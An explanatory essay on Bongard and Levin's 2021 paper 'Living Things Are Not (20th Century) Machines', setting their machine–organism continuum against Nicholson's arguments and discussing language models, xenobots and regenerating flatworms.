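# Bongard and Levin on whether organisms are machines, and what their answer means for AI

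## The dispute over organisms as machines, and what the 2021 paper claims

*Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, by Josh Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont, and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who also holds a post at Harvard's Wyss Institute, appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Ecology and Evolution* on 16 March 2021. It addresses the old question of whether living things are machines. Bongard and Levin argue that organisms are unlike the machines engineers built in the 20th century and earlier, but that those machines are only a small part of what a machine can be. In their view, once learning systems, evolved designs and part-living devices are included, organisms and machines lie on one continuum with no sharp border.

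The paper belongs to a collection on the analogy between brains and computers, which two evolutionary biologists and a computer scientist began assembling in autumn 2020. In their editorial, *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy*, Matassi, Martinez and Mishra (2023) call Bongard and Levin's view "certainly optimistic" and contrast it with three other contributions whose authors hold, in different ways, that the human mind has properties no digital computer can imitate. Most of the collection concerns brains, but Bongard and Levin's question covers cells, tissues and whole organisms. People have disputed whether organisms are machines for nearly four centuries.

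### Mechanicism, from clocks to the genetic program

Mechanicism is the view that an organism is a kind of machine and can be explained by its parts and how they interact. People had compared animals with devices since antiquity, but the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson (2013) recounts in *Organisms* that Descartes went further. Descartes held that organisms were machines, and that they differed from clocks and mills only in how intricate they were. His *Treatise on Man* describes imaginary automata that God has made to resemble people. He meant readers to conclude that a full account of the automaton also explains the human body. In a later work he stated directly that the body is a machine.

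After that, biologists compared the organism to the technology of the day: first a clock, then a steam engine that burns fuel to do work, then a chemical factory, then a computer. In *Is the cell really a machine?*, Nicholson (2019) traces the same habit in descriptions of the single cell. One author in 1899 called the cell "a little engine with admirably adapted parts". In 1962 another defined it as an automatic factory for making more automatic factories like itself, with a large computer at the centre.

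Molecular biologists borrowed the distinction between software and hardware from computing. They treated genes as the instructions and the cell's large molecules as the hardware that carries them out. This led to the idea that DNA holds a "genetic program" that directs the cell to make particular molecules, which assemble into stable "molecular machines" with fixed jobs. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod concluded that "the cell is indeed a machine".

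### Organicism

Organicism is the view that organisms are self-organising wholes that cannot be fully understood as assemblies of parts. It took shape between the two world wars, and Nicholson and Gawne (2015), in *Neither logical empiricism nor vitalism, but organicism*, describe it as an alternative to both mechanicism and vitalism. The leading vitalist, the embryologist Hans Driesch, had found that a disturbed embryo regenerates and rearranges its parts. Driesch thought no machine could do this, so he proposed that an immaterial regulator, the "entelechy", steers development. Critics replied that the entelechy only renamed the problem, and that nothing can redirect matter without doing physical work.

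The organicists agreed with Driesch that living systems behave as wholes, but rejected his entelechy. They included the physiologist John Scott Haldane and the biologists Edward Stuart Russell, Joseph Woodger and Joseph Needham in Britain, Ludwig von Bertalanffy in Austria and William Ritter in the United States. They held that biological explanation has to start from the whole organism, that organisation rather than a special substance makes a thing alive, and that biology needs concepts that physics and chemistry do not supply. To illustrate the point about substance, Woodger imagined dropping a large bomb on a town and calling the debris "town-plasm". No amount of research on town-plasm would show how towns are organised.

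They disagreed about how biologists should treat organisation. Haldane and Russell took it as an axiom. Needham, Woodger and Bertalanffy thought this defeatist, and wanted biologists to find out what organisation consists of. If biologists can work out how an organism's organisation functions, engineers might one day build something with the same organisation. The younger group did not dwell on this consequence of their position, but it matters for Bongard and Levin.

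### Nicholson's two arguments

Bongard and Levin name several opponents of the machine view, but they answer only Nicholson's list of machine properties point by point. His case has two parts, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

According to the 2013 argument, organisms and machines both obey natural laws, turn energy into work, have parts that differ from the whole, and work towards ends. But a machine's purpose is extrinsic, coming from outside and serving a maker or user, whereas an organism's purpose is intrinsic, arising within the organism and serving its own continuation.

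Nicholson borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, and an air conditioner's pump moves cooling fluid. Each has a function because it does something for the whole it belongs to. The air conditioner in turn does something for its owner, but the elephant is not *for* anything. Nicholson concludes that a machine has a function as a whole, while in an organism only the parts do. Farm animals seem to be a counterexample, since a cow is good for the farmer. Nicholson replies that the farmer has given an extra function to a creature that already acts on its own behalf.

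The distinction rests on how organisms are organised, not on consciousness. An organism's parts produce, repair and replace one another, so the organism exists only for as long as it keeps working. A thermostat, by contrast, is still a thermostat when it is switched off. The whole organism also affects what its parts are like. In experiments of the 1940s, newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes grew larger cells, yet a duct in the kidney kept its usual size and thickness with fewer cells. The duct was five to eight cells around in embryos with one set of chromosomes, three to five in normal embryos, which have two sets, and one to three in embryos with five.

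Nicholson does not make intrinsic purpose depend on a system's origin. He allows that synthetic biologists couldant it to a system built from scratch, if that system produced, maintained and regenerated itself. His argument therefore leaves open whether an AI system could ever have intrinsic purpose.

In the 1940s the cyberneticists, who studied control by feedback in animals and machines, argued that a self-steering torpedo is as purposive as a living thing that behaves the same way. Bongard and Levin use the word "goal" in the cybernetic sense, to mean a state that a system returns to or works towards when something disturbs it, with no claim that the system is conscious. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, and so do the organs of a tadpole's head, which, Bongard and Levin report, move towards their places in a frog's face wherever they start.

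Nicholson objects that behaviour is evidence of purpose but cannot constitute it, because very different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the eighteenth century the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that ate grain and later excreted, and physiologists took it seriously in their debates about digestion. An examination after Vaucanson's death showed that the grain never reached the other end and that the operator had loaded fake droppings before each show. The duck is a strong argument against judging by inputs and outputs, but a weaker one against attributing goals to a thermostat, whose feedback loop is real. A thermostat can have a goal in the cybernetic sense of a state it holds to, and still lack intrinsic purpose in Nicholson's sense, which concerns who benefits.

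The 2019 argument is about cells, and about what biologists have in mind when they call a cell a machine. Nicholson picks out four properties of machines:

1. A machine has a parts list and a blueprint, so that someone who has never seen one could build any number of near-identical copies.
2. Tight constraints hold its operation to specific functions, which is why people can predict and control it.
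3. It is highly efficient, because it goes through exactly the same steps in every cycle.
4. Its operation can stop and start again, so an engineer can interrupt it and examine the parts without harm to the structure.

The parts list and the possibility of interruption encourage biologists to think they can explain a cell from its components alone, while constraint and efficiency encourage them to think it runs like clockwork. Nicholson argues that cells fit neither expectation, for two physical reasons. A cell keeps its form only by constantly exchanging energy and matter with its surroundings, as a whirlpool keeps its shape while water passes through it, and it dies if the supply stops. Cells are also so small that random molecular motion affects them much more than it affects everyday machines. Older laboratory methods hid this by averaging over huge numbers of molecules. Methods that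 track single molecules in living cells now show constant turnover in structures that had looked fixed, and randomness in processes that biologists had expected to follow a program.

Bongard and Levin read the four properties as necessary features of any machine, and reply that 21st-century machines increasingly lack them. Nicholson makes a more modest claim, that there are many kinds of machine and these properties are the ones that matter in current versions of the machine view of the cell. Nicholson drew the list from familiar devices, so it can go out of date as engineers build unfamiliar ones. Such machines can't make the distinction between kinds of purpose out of date, because a machine may be unpredictable and wasteful, have no blueprint that anyone could write down, and still do all its work for somebody else.

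### A theory of life or a research aid

Nicholson thinks the machine idea is wrong as a theory of what an organism is, but valuable, and to some extent necessary, as an aid to research. Nicholson argues that it has served biology well because an organ or a protein, taken on its own, does resemble a machine in that it depends on something outside itself (the rest of the organism) to make and repair it. Biologists can therefore learn a lot by studying isolated parts as machines. The method works less well on early embryos, whose parts are not yet distinct. Nicholson is more critical of using the machine as a teaching image, because talk of "molecular machines" let creationists argue that organisms, like machines, must have a designer.

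Bongard and Levin treat their question as one about research. They write that all scientific frameworks may be metaphors, and that what matters is whether a suitable machine metaphor helps advance experiments and concepts. If they claimed only this, Nicholson could agree with much of it. But they also claim that organisms and machines form a continuum, which is a claim about what those things are, and a metaphor's usefulness in the laboratory does not establish it. Nicholson warns against inferring that a theory is true because a method works.

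### The three claims

Bongard and Levin open by claiming that people who deny that living things are machines rely on an outdated notion of "machine". As a starting point for discussion, they define a machine as any system that magnifies and partly or completely automates an agent's ability to change the world. Its parts should be several steps removed from raw materials, and it should come from rational design, evolution or both. It must also be controllable, by physical intervention or by signals and messages. The definition covers software, synthetic organisms and domesticated plants and animals.

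On this definition the farmer's cow is a machine, while Nicholson would call it an organism that someone has put to use. These descriptions are compatible, because Bongard and Levin define a machine by its use to some agent, Nicholson defines an organism by its maintenance of itself, and one thing can satisfy both definitions. The dispute is therefore partly verbal. The remaining question is whether anything engineers have built maintains itself as the cow does, and the new definition doesn't help answer it. Bongard and Levin also present their update in a table of seven classical properties of machines, five of which correspond to Nicholson's four. The entry closest to the 2013 distinction concerns AI systems that acquire and modify goals, but Bongard and Levin don't say there whom the goals serve.

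Bongard and Levin's most important claim is that living things and machines lie on a continuum, along which systems differ by degree in how far people can control them and how much agency they have. They argue that neither material (protoplasm or silicon) nor origin (evolution or design) divides these systems into two distinct groups. They base this partly on hybrids, in which living tissue and engineered parts work as one, and on organisms that a computer helped to design, such as xenobots, small moving bodies built from frog cells.

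The rest comes from machine behaviour, the study of machines by observing and testing what they do, as biologists study animals. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, proposed this as a field in its own right, and Bongard was one of the 23 authors. They gave two practical reasons: the code that specifies and trains a model can be short even when its makers don't understand the trained model, and companies often keep code and data secret, so outsiders see only inputs and outputs. The group borrowed its scheme from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who explained an animal's behaviour by its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. However, they introduced the parallel with the words "Despite fundamental differences between machines and animals". Researchers can use the same methods to study different kinds of things,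 and Vaucanson's duck shows how far observing behaviour can mislead. Machine behaviour supports the continuum only if there is some further reason to think that machines and animals are alike in more than how they can be studied.

Finally, Bongard and Levin claim that biology and computer science are both branches of information science that work in different media, and that the two are merging into a field that studies computation in all kinds of physical bodies.

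Bongard and Levin deny that their view is a new form of mechanicism. They say they "see life from the organicist perspective" and reject the idea that molecules alone account for order in living things. They aim to elevate the idea of a machine without diminishing that of life. The organicist label partly fits them. They share the older organicists' emphasis on wholes and organisation, but Woodger and Bertalanffy also fought to keep biology independent of the physical sciences. Merging biology with computer science fits poorly with that goal, even if computer science is not physics.

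Levin has since gone further. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, attribute the long dispute to an apparent mismatch between molecular mechanisms and the goal-driven agents that emerge from them. In a March 2025 essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin still identifies with the organicist tradition but rejects both slogans, "living things are machines" and "living things are not machines". In this view, calling something a machine means proposing a set of tools for dealing with it, and experiments determine how well those tools work. Levin does "largely agree" with the narrower statement that the machines people have made so far are nothing like life, but expects such statements to become outdated very soon.

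## Do learning and evolved machines still differ from organisms?

Bongard and Levin organise most of their argument around eight contrasts that people commonly draw between machines and living things:

- Machines stand alone, while living things depend on one another.
- Machines are predictable, while living things are not.
- People design machines, while living things evolve.
- Machines consist of separate modules, while living things have similar structure and function at many scales.
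- Machines can never have intelligence, consciousness or agency, while living things can.
- Researchers can understand a machine by taking it apart, but not a living thing.
- AI systems are only software, while living things have bodies.
- Machines have a clear division between hardware and software, while living things do not.

Bongard and Levin answer most of the proposed differences between machines and organisms with examples of machines that do not fit. Learning machines get their behaviour from training on data or rewards, not from instructions written by a designer. They are mainly relevant to the claims about predictability, human design and whether something can be studied by taking it apart.

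### What training changes

A programmer writes every rule in an ordinary payroll program, so someone who wants to know why a payslip is wrong can read the line responsible. The language model behind a chatbot has no such lines. Its engineers choose the layout of a network, the training text and a learning rule, but nobody chooses the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. During training, the network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a score called the loss, L, measures how wrong the prediction was. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each weight w would change the loss. In its simplest form, the learning rule then replaces w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. After an enormous number of these corrections, and further rounds that reward good answers, the model can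 draft a contract or debug a program.

Bongard and Levin suggest specifying the algorithm that builds a machine rather than the machine itself, which is far more complex. They make the same point about evolutionary algorithms, which score many candidate designs, keep the best and vary them over many rounds. Engineers have used these algorithms to design jet engines, consumer products and robots. People usually still write the scoring rule, although some versions have no target and search only for novelty. Some printers can print and assemble almost all of their own parts.

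These examples refute the view that a machine is by definition something a person designed in detail. Nicholson doesn't hold that view, and told the interviewer Jain (2016), in *Organisms or Machines?*, that "the question of origins is not that important". The contrast between evolved and designed things was weak, and Nicholson's argument doesn't depend on it.

As examples of unpredictability in machines, Bongard and Levin cite training methods that add randomness so that learning doesn't get stuck on a partial solution, and swarms of robots whose joint behaviour nobody can predict from the individual robots. They also cite the difficulty of foreseeing a new technology's most popular use, though this is more a fact about markets than about machines. They say living systems have to be unpredictable because predators can exploit a reliable organism.

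In *The Organism as a System*, Nicholson (2026) argues that a machine is regular as a whole because every part is, whereas an organism can be regular even when its parts are not. He revives the ideas of the twentieth-century developmental biologist Paul Weiss, who observed that a frog egg reliably becomes a frog, although individual cells take widely different routes even in closely related embryos under the same conditions. Weiss compared this to a river delta, where the water will certainly reach the sea but nobody can predict how the branches will run.

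A language model fits neither Nicholson's picture of a machine nor his picture of an organism. Each calculation inside it is determined by its inputs, and the only randomness is usually a deliberate random draw among likely next fragments of text. Yet its makers often cannot predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar request. This is roughly the reverse of Weiss's embryo, which develops predictably as a whole although its small parts vary. The model's unpredictability is therefore poor evidence that it resembles an organism.

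### Taking a network apart

Bongard and Levin write that looking at one connection or one local cluster in a deep network "provides little understanding" of what the whole network will do, and that reductionist approaches to AI are rapidly losing explanatory power. They add that even fairly simple machines are hard to analyze with today's tools, and cite the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who tried their field's standard methods on a simple microprocessor and learned little about how it worked. But this example counts against their argument, because engineers designed the chip and understand it completely, so the failure was in the methods.

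The statement about single connections has held up better than the general one. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, have made progress by studying parts other than single connections. In March 2025 a group at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The group trained a second, more readable network to stand in for components of the first and represent their activity as "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step before it answered Austin. When the group swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is ordinary reductionist explanation, in which researchers find a part, change it and get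 the effect they predicted. But the group said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Bongard and Levin could make a better argument here than the one they do. Nicholson holds that taking a machine apart explains it because this reverses how someone put it together. Taking an organism apart does not, in his view, reverse how it formed, because the fertilised egg is already a whole and its parts form later, inside it. But a language model isn't assembled from separately made parts either. The network has all its connections before training begins, and the parts that do recognisable work form within it. In this respect, training is more like the development of an embryo than the assembly of a watch. The likeness is limited, because an outside procedure adjusts the network, whereas an embryo develops itself.

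### The four properties, tried on a language model

Nicholson listed four properties of machines: a blueprint, tight constraint, efficiency and the possibility of interruption. Bongard and Levin answer that 21st-century machines increasingly lack these properties. A language model is a fair test case because few machines in common use are less like a clock.

Bongard and Levin say it is getting harder to write a specification that covers all the ways a machine may change. This is true of behaviour, since a reader can't tell from a file of weights what the model will do. But Nicholson asked whether a stranger with the specification could build any number of near-identical copies, and anyone with the weights, a description of the network and enough hardware can do that. The copies will be more alike than any two clocks from the same factory. Someone who had only the training recipe would get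 a somewhat different model, because the random starting weights would differ. No organism comes with anything like the weights file. Even identical twins, who share a genome, differ down to the arrangement of their cells.

Bongard and Levin's reply to Nicholson succeeds on the question of constraint. Nicholson thought that people can predict and control a machine because its designers restrict it to specific functions. But a single language model translates, writes software and argues about philosophy, and its makers discover much of what it can do by testing it after training. In their table of outdated machine properties, Bongard and Levin answer the claim about constraint by saying that AI systems acquire and modify goals. They didn't need to claim that much, since a system can escape tight constraint without having goals.

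Nicholson calls machines efficient in the sense that they go through exactly the same steps in every cycle. Bongard and Levin take efficiency to mean absence of waste, and reply that evolved machines are often inefficient because, like organisms, they carry duplicated functions and functions that once did something else. But a standard language model is still efficient in Nicholson's sense, however wasteful its layers are, because it runs the same layers in the same order for each fragment of text it produces. Some models send different fragments through different sub-networks, but they do so by a fixed rule.

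A language model is stored as a file, and an operator can stop it halfway through a sentence, save its state, copy it to a thousand other computers and resume next year from the same point. Bongard and Levin's reply doesn't address this. They describe the property of machines at issue as the ability to halt, disassemble, understand, repair and reassemble them. They reply that modern machines increasingly resist both reductionist manipulation and explanation, and that modern technologies are useful only in the right technological surroundings. But an operator can pause or copy a model without taking it apart or understanding it. In their table, they answer instead that machines now modify their internal structure while running, but an operator could pause a self-modifying program between any two modifications.

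Missing that point is unfortunate because it links Nicholson's list to his argument about purpose. He told Jain that organisms have no "off" switch, because an organism that stops working stops existing. That gives it something to keep working for. The 2026 paper repeats that systems, unlike machines, "cannot be turned off". As stated, the rule has exceptions. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos and thaw them years later, and some small animals survive drying out almost completely. Bongard and Levin could have used such cases to argue that life, too, can stop and start. But an embryo survives freezing only if the procedure protects its delicate structure, and nobody can save its state and load it into different cells. Stopping a language model, by contrast, is routine and carries no risk.

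### Goal-seeking at every level

Bongard and Levin concede one difference, which is that living things pursue goals, in the cybernetic sense, at many levels at once. In their example, a group of tadpoles swims in a circle, which keeps nutrients flowing past the animals' gills. Each tadpole also competes with the others, its tissues compete for resources, and its cells hold their own chemistry steady. They think this arrangement also helps evolution, because the parts can compensate for some of the harm a mutation does, so fewer mutations are disastrous and useful ones can accumulate.

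Bongard and Levin call self-similarity across scales "a real difference" between how engineers build machines and how living things are put together, but say it separates the two only "for now". They see no deep reason why the difference should last. As a sign that it is fading, they expect robot "cancer", in which parts of a machine defect from the goals of the whole, to stop being rare before long. Their table is less careful. It lists "multi-scale systems of active, goal-seeking components" among the reasons why "current and future machines" are not distinct from life, without separating what engineers have built from what the text only predicts.

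Levin still made this concession four years later, when he wrote that most of today's machines do not use life's architecture of active material at all scales. Language models are an example. Engineers can add a level above a single model by combining several into a team with a common task, but there is nothing comparable below it. If someone corrupts a weight, the neighbouring weights do not restore it. Damage to a few weights may do little harm because the network has spare capacity.

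### How much the new definition takes in

Early in the paper, Bongard and Levin describe a machine as a device built on rational principles that let people predict its behaviour with some accuracy. They finally propose a much wider definition, which covers anything designed or evolved that responds to control and extends an agent's power to change the world, whether or not that agent is sentient.

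A boulder falls outside this definition, since neither design nor evolution produced it. It is hard to find an organism that clearly falls outside it. A wild wolf has no owner, but if an agent need not be sentient, the wolf's own cells might count as agents whose reach its body extends. The definition also groups together things that users have to treat differently. Jain asked Nicholson about bacteria that engineers have altered to make biofuel. Nicholson replied that the bacteria still make all the other chemicals they need to stay alive, and that people can exploit an organism only if their purposes do not conflict with its drive to survive. A refinery pump also needs maintenance, but it does not have to keep itself alive while it serves its users.

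Gomez-Marin and Zhang (2022), in *Emergent Behavior in Animal-Inspired Robotics*, object to insisting that organisms are machines of a kind "we have not invented yet", though they don't name Bongard and Levin. They argue that the claim is false if "machine" means the machines that exist, and "just empty" if it also covers every machine anyone might ever build, because no discovery about organisms could then count against it. They don't object to using robots as models, and they recommend that researchers build a robot, pretend to forget how it works, and check whether the methods used on animals can reveal how it works.

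The objection holds against part of the 2021 paper. Bongard and Levin say that technology "can (and will)" overcome the differences people have generally cited, and whenever they admit that a difference remains, they leave it to the future. They do allow for failure, since they say that finding out which differences, if any, are essential is a task for the coming decades. But they do not say how to recognize an essential difference, so their prediction is very hard to test.

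The philosopher Robert Hanna replied to Bongard and Levin in 2024 in *Organic Systems, Mechanical Systems, The Dependency of The Mechanical on The Organic*. Hanna accepts most of the core of their argument but calls the conclusion a non sequitur, using an analogy with logic. In a consistent system no statement is both true and false, while in an inconsistent one, as Hanna defines it, every statement is both. Logicians have also built "paraconsistent" systems, which tolerate some contradictions without accepting every statement. These systems don't blur the line between consistency and inconsistency, and nobody could describe them without that distinction. Hanna argues that a system with both organic and mechanical parts likewise presupposes the distinction between organic and mechanical.

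Hanna is right that mixed cases do not abolish a distinction, but they don't show that it is sharp either. Grey presupposes black and white, yet greys still form a continuous range, much as Bongard and Levin claim machines and organisms do. Hanna needs a reason to think the two poles differ in kind, and the definitions meant to supply it are odd. A mechanical system, for Hanna, is computable, reversible in time and in thermodynamic equilibrium. An organic one is uncomputable, irreversible, purposive and far from equilibrium. A running steam engine is neither reversible nor in equilibrium, and neither is a computer giving off heat. Hardly any working machine is mechanical by this standard, so Hanna's definition is too narrow, whereas Bongard and Levin's is too wide. Hanna also asserts, without demonstrating it, that organisms are uncomputable.

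Nicholson's *The Organism as a System*, which appeared on 22 October 2026, cites nothing by Bongard or Levin, and the machines it describes have the fixed parts and clockwork precision that Bongard and Levin call outdated. But Nicholson quotes Weiss, who wrote that to be like an organism, a machine would have to build itself and also keep "reproducing spare parts for the replacement of worn-out units". Newer machines have yet to meet both conditions. Printers that make most of their own parts partly meet the first. A language model meets neither, and technicians replace the chips it runs on.

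### "Machine" as a choice of tools

Bongard and Levin later took a different approach in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023), arguing that the word "are" in "living things are computers" wrongly assumes a single privileged view. They propose instead that something is a computer, in a given context, to the degree that treating it as one helps an observer predict and control it better than rival metaphors do. Much of the paper is about "polycomputing", in which the same material computes different things at the same time for different observers. An observer may be part of an organism, in which case the test is whether it gains an adaptive advantage by reading its neighbour's activity as information.

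In 2023, Bongard and Levin also used "machine" more narrowly, to mean things that can compute. This definition excludes combustion engines and flywheels only until somebody finds a way to compute with them, so a flywheel could come to count as a machine without itself changing.

Levin and Watson also call their approach pragmatist, and discuss where particular machine metaphors help biologists and where they fail. Levin takes the idea furthest in his 2025 essay, where he treats "machine" as a proposed set of tools. In his view, an orthopaedic surgeon should treat the body as a mechanical device and a psychotherapist should not, but neither has discovered what the body really is. Levin denies that this lets everyone choose whatever description they like, because we can test whether the tools work. He would therefore use experiments to decide how a specialist in regenerative medicine should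 view a patient's cells, and he thinks results so far favour treating cells and groups of cells as having something like minds.

In the essay, Levin also complains that organicists deny that knowing an organism's parts reveals everything it can do, yet assume that knowing a machine's parts does. Trained networks support his complaint, because their developers have access to every weight and still learn what the models can do by testing them.

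This answer deals with the charge of emptiness, because "this engineering method will make these cells regrow a limb" can turn out to be false, while "cells are machines" is hard to test. But it also undermines much of the 2021 argument. If descriptions are only tools, then advances in engineering cannot have shown that organicists were mistaken about what machines are. Nicholson's distinction is then one more tool, and may be the best one for somebody asking how a cell stays alive. The continuum, too, cannot be a fact about the world that holds whoever is looking. Levin doesn't quite accept this. He says in the essay that all systems belong on one spectrum because they all have aspects that suit mechanical tools and aspects that suit psychological ones, which is a claim about the systems themselves.

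It is difficult to say which tools work on a thing without implying something about how the thing works. We change a clock by rewiring it and a dog by training it, and the reason must lie in how clocks and dogs work. A pragmatist who heeds Nicholson's warning against mistaking a useful idea for a true one still has to explain why a tool works on one thing and fails on another. One obvious place to look for the explanation is whether the thing maintains itself.

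## Xenobots, two-headed flatworms and hybrids as evidence

Bongard and Levin use xenobots, regenerating flatworms and part-living devices as evidence that no clear line separates organisms from machines. They had helped make the first xenobots a year earlier. A xenobot closes its own cuts, but a biologist carved it by hand into a shape selected by a computer program.

### Evolving a body and building it

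Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, designed moving bodies from two kinds of frog tissue: skin, which is passive, and heart muscle, which contracts. In their simulation, each body was a cluster of small cubes of one kind or the other. They searched for a fast body with an evolutionary algorithm:

1. The program generates a population of random bodies.
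2. It simulates each body for ten seconds, with the muscle cubes contracting twice a second, and scores it by how far it ends up from where it started.
3. It deletes low-scoring bodies and replaces them with randomly altered copies of better ones.
4. It repeats the scoring and replacement many times, then returns the best body it has found.

The team ran the search 100 times, each from a different random population. They then scrambled the timing of the muscle contractions and ranked the winning bodies by how well they kept moving, because a body that needs perfect timing would probably fail in a dish. They also rejected bodies that were more than half muscle, which uses a lot of energy, and bodies with notches so narrow that living tissue would close them.

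To build the chosen design, the biologist Douglas Blackiston took tissue from frog embryos and placed the part that would become heart muscle between two layers that would become skin. After the layers had healed together for an hour, Blackiston carved them with forceps and a fine cauterising wire. The team also suppressed the cilia, the beating hairs on a young frog's skin, so that only muscle could move the body.

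The designs from the first round of simulation did not work in the dish. In simulation they bounded over land and spent an average of 47% of each stride off the ground, but the real bodies never left the bottom of the dish. After the team added water and random muscle timing to the simulation, the new designs touched the ground 93% of the time.

The team built six copies of one of these designs and recorded 27 runs of ten minutes each. The copies moved in the direction the simulation had predicted (P < 0.01, meaning that so good a match would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries). They travelled significantly less far when turned upside down, as the simulated body did, so the shape mattered. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted direction for this one design. The team also evolved a body that carried objects in a pouch, but it worked only in simulation.

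The bodies did some things the program had not designed. The program treated the timing of the muscle cells as noise, but the real heart cells synchronised their contractions without help, which helped the bodies move. The bodies also repaired cuts and lived for days or weeks without food.

### Copies made from loose cells

A later experiment by the team used no muscle. Frog embryo cells that normally become skin, left together in a mild salt solution, form a ball of about 3,000 cells and grow cilia. The ball swims for 10 to 14 days, until it has used up its energy stores from the egg. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells grew into new swimming balls over five days. No new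 balls formed in dishes that held only loose cells.

The researchers moved the offspring to a fresh dish, added more loose cells and waited for another generation. Four of the five trials stopped after one generation and the fifth reached two, an average of 1.2. To improve on this, they evolved the parents' shape in simulation, scoring each shape by

f = g + s/p

where g is the number of generations achieved, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the size a pile needs to become a new body. The fraction gives credit for near misses, which helps because few random shapes replicate at all. The best shape that the team could build was a C with a narrow mouth. In three trials, C-shaped parents led to two, three and four generations, an average of three, although a fungal infection cut the first trial short. The improvement was statistically significant, but it rests on only eight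 trials.

The C-shaped parents had spherical offspring, so the shape the algorithm had designed disappeared after one generation, and someone would have had to carve it again. The parents also grew none of the material for their offspring, which a person supplied from frog embryos. Brown (2021), in the University of Vermont's announcement *Team builds first living robots*, described xenobots building copies of themselves "Again and again", but no trial got past four generations.

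The experiment bears on Nicholson's claim that machines have blueprints. Engineers have usually assumed that a self-copying machine needs a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint describing all three. Kriegman and colleagues found no distinct structures in their xenobots that correspond to these. A machine without a blueprint would count against Nicholson's claim, but he expects living cells to lack one. Xenobots are therefore a counterexample only if they are machines, and their makers disagree about what they are.

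### What the makers think they made

Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2023) set out four separate views in *Biological Robots*. Blackiston does not consider xenobots organisms "by any definition" and says that their muscles and cilia behave like "windup toys". Embryologists had known for decades that ciliated frog tissue moves, and the simplest xenobots are animal caps, pieces of embryo that embryologists routinely remove and study. Blackiston prefers "biomachine" and describes xenobot replication as fragile because the experimenter has to tune several conditions carefully. Sam Kriegman calls xenobots robots because people combined and shaped the tissue to get the behaviour they wanted.

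Levin defines a xenobot as a "proto-organism" that frog skin cells form by default once they no longer receive instructions from the rest of the embryo. In Blackiston and colleagues' 2022 preprint of *Biological Robots*, Levin wrote that "nothing was added" to the cells. This fairly describes the swimming balls but not the 2020 bodies, which contained heart muscle that Blackiston had added. In the same preprint, Bongard rejects sorting things into categories at all, arguing that the boundaries people draw do not match divisions in nature.

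Xenobots support Bongard and Levin's claim that origin does not divide organisms from machines. Natural selection shaped the cells, an algorithm selected the body plan and a person built the xenobot, so it is neither wholly evolved nor wholly designed. But Nicholson had already said that origins matter little. Xenobots do not support Bongard and Levin's claim that material does not divide organisms from machines either, because every part of a xenobot is a living cell. Evidence about material would have to come from systems that are not made entirely of cells.

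Later biobots have the same limitation. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023) describes "anthrobots", moving bodies that form from adult human airway cells with an unaltered genome. Anthrobots show that the effect does not depend on frog or embryonic cells, but they too consist wholly of living cells.

Kriegman also warns against reading too much into how xenobots move. They sometimes seem interested in an object and return to examine it, but a bundle of motors with no senses does the same when something tips it into a new position. When the essay appeared, the team knew of no way for a whole xenobot to sense something and steer in response. In 2025, Vaibhav Pai, Levin and colleagues reported in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells freed from organismal influence* that xenobots switch many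 genes on or off compared with embryos of the same age, and that sound changes how they move. Xenobots therefore respond to at least one outside signal, but this does not show that they use sound to achieve anything.

### Flatworms that regrow two heads

The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* can regrow its whole body from a fragment. Its cells exchange electrical signals through channels called gap junctions, and Levin's laboratory tested whether these signals help determine what grows where. For *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off worms and kept the middle pieces for up to three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. They then moved the pieces to spring water, where octanol leaves the tissues within about a day.

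Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% grew a head at each end, 72% grew into normal-looking worms and the rest developed abnormally. The researchers then cut the heads off 100 of the two-headed worms in plain water, and all 100 grew two heads again. The worms kept regrowing two heads over months of repeated cutting, although nobody had edited their genes.

The octanol had also affected the worms that looked normal, although the researchers at first assumed it had not. When they cut 155 of these worms again in plain water, 23% grew two heads, almost the same share as after the original treatment. Before the second cut, the worms had matched untreated ones in their tissues, the distribution of their stem cells and the activity of genes that mark head and tail, but the pattern of voltage across their bodies was different. When the researchers used another drug to change the voltage in two-headed worms,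 some went back to growing one head.

The worms therefore carry a lasting record, outside their DNA sequence, that affects what they grow after an injury. Durant and colleagues call this record a "pattern memory". The reversal is the best evidence that voltage is part of the record and not just a side effect of it. In cybernetic terms, the worm stops growing when it reaches a target anatomy, and the experiment changed that target.

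The philosopher Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, examines the further step of treating such cells as information processors. Rorot says researchers use what they know about signalling in brains to interpret similar structures elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to start, but it can mislead, because one structure may do several jobs, and a property attributed to other structures by analogy with brains cannot then serve as evidence about brains. Rorot thinks the flatworm work is better supported than comparable claims about plant "synapses", since Levin's group tested its interpretation by intervening.

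### Which part is the software?

Bongard and Levin use the flatworms to argue that the network of cells is the hardware that builds the body, the genome is the specification for that hardware, and the voltage pattern is data that the cells use. The usual picture instead treats DNA as software and the cell as hardware. In their account, an experimenter can change the data without changing the hardware, as a user can edit a document without modifying the computer.

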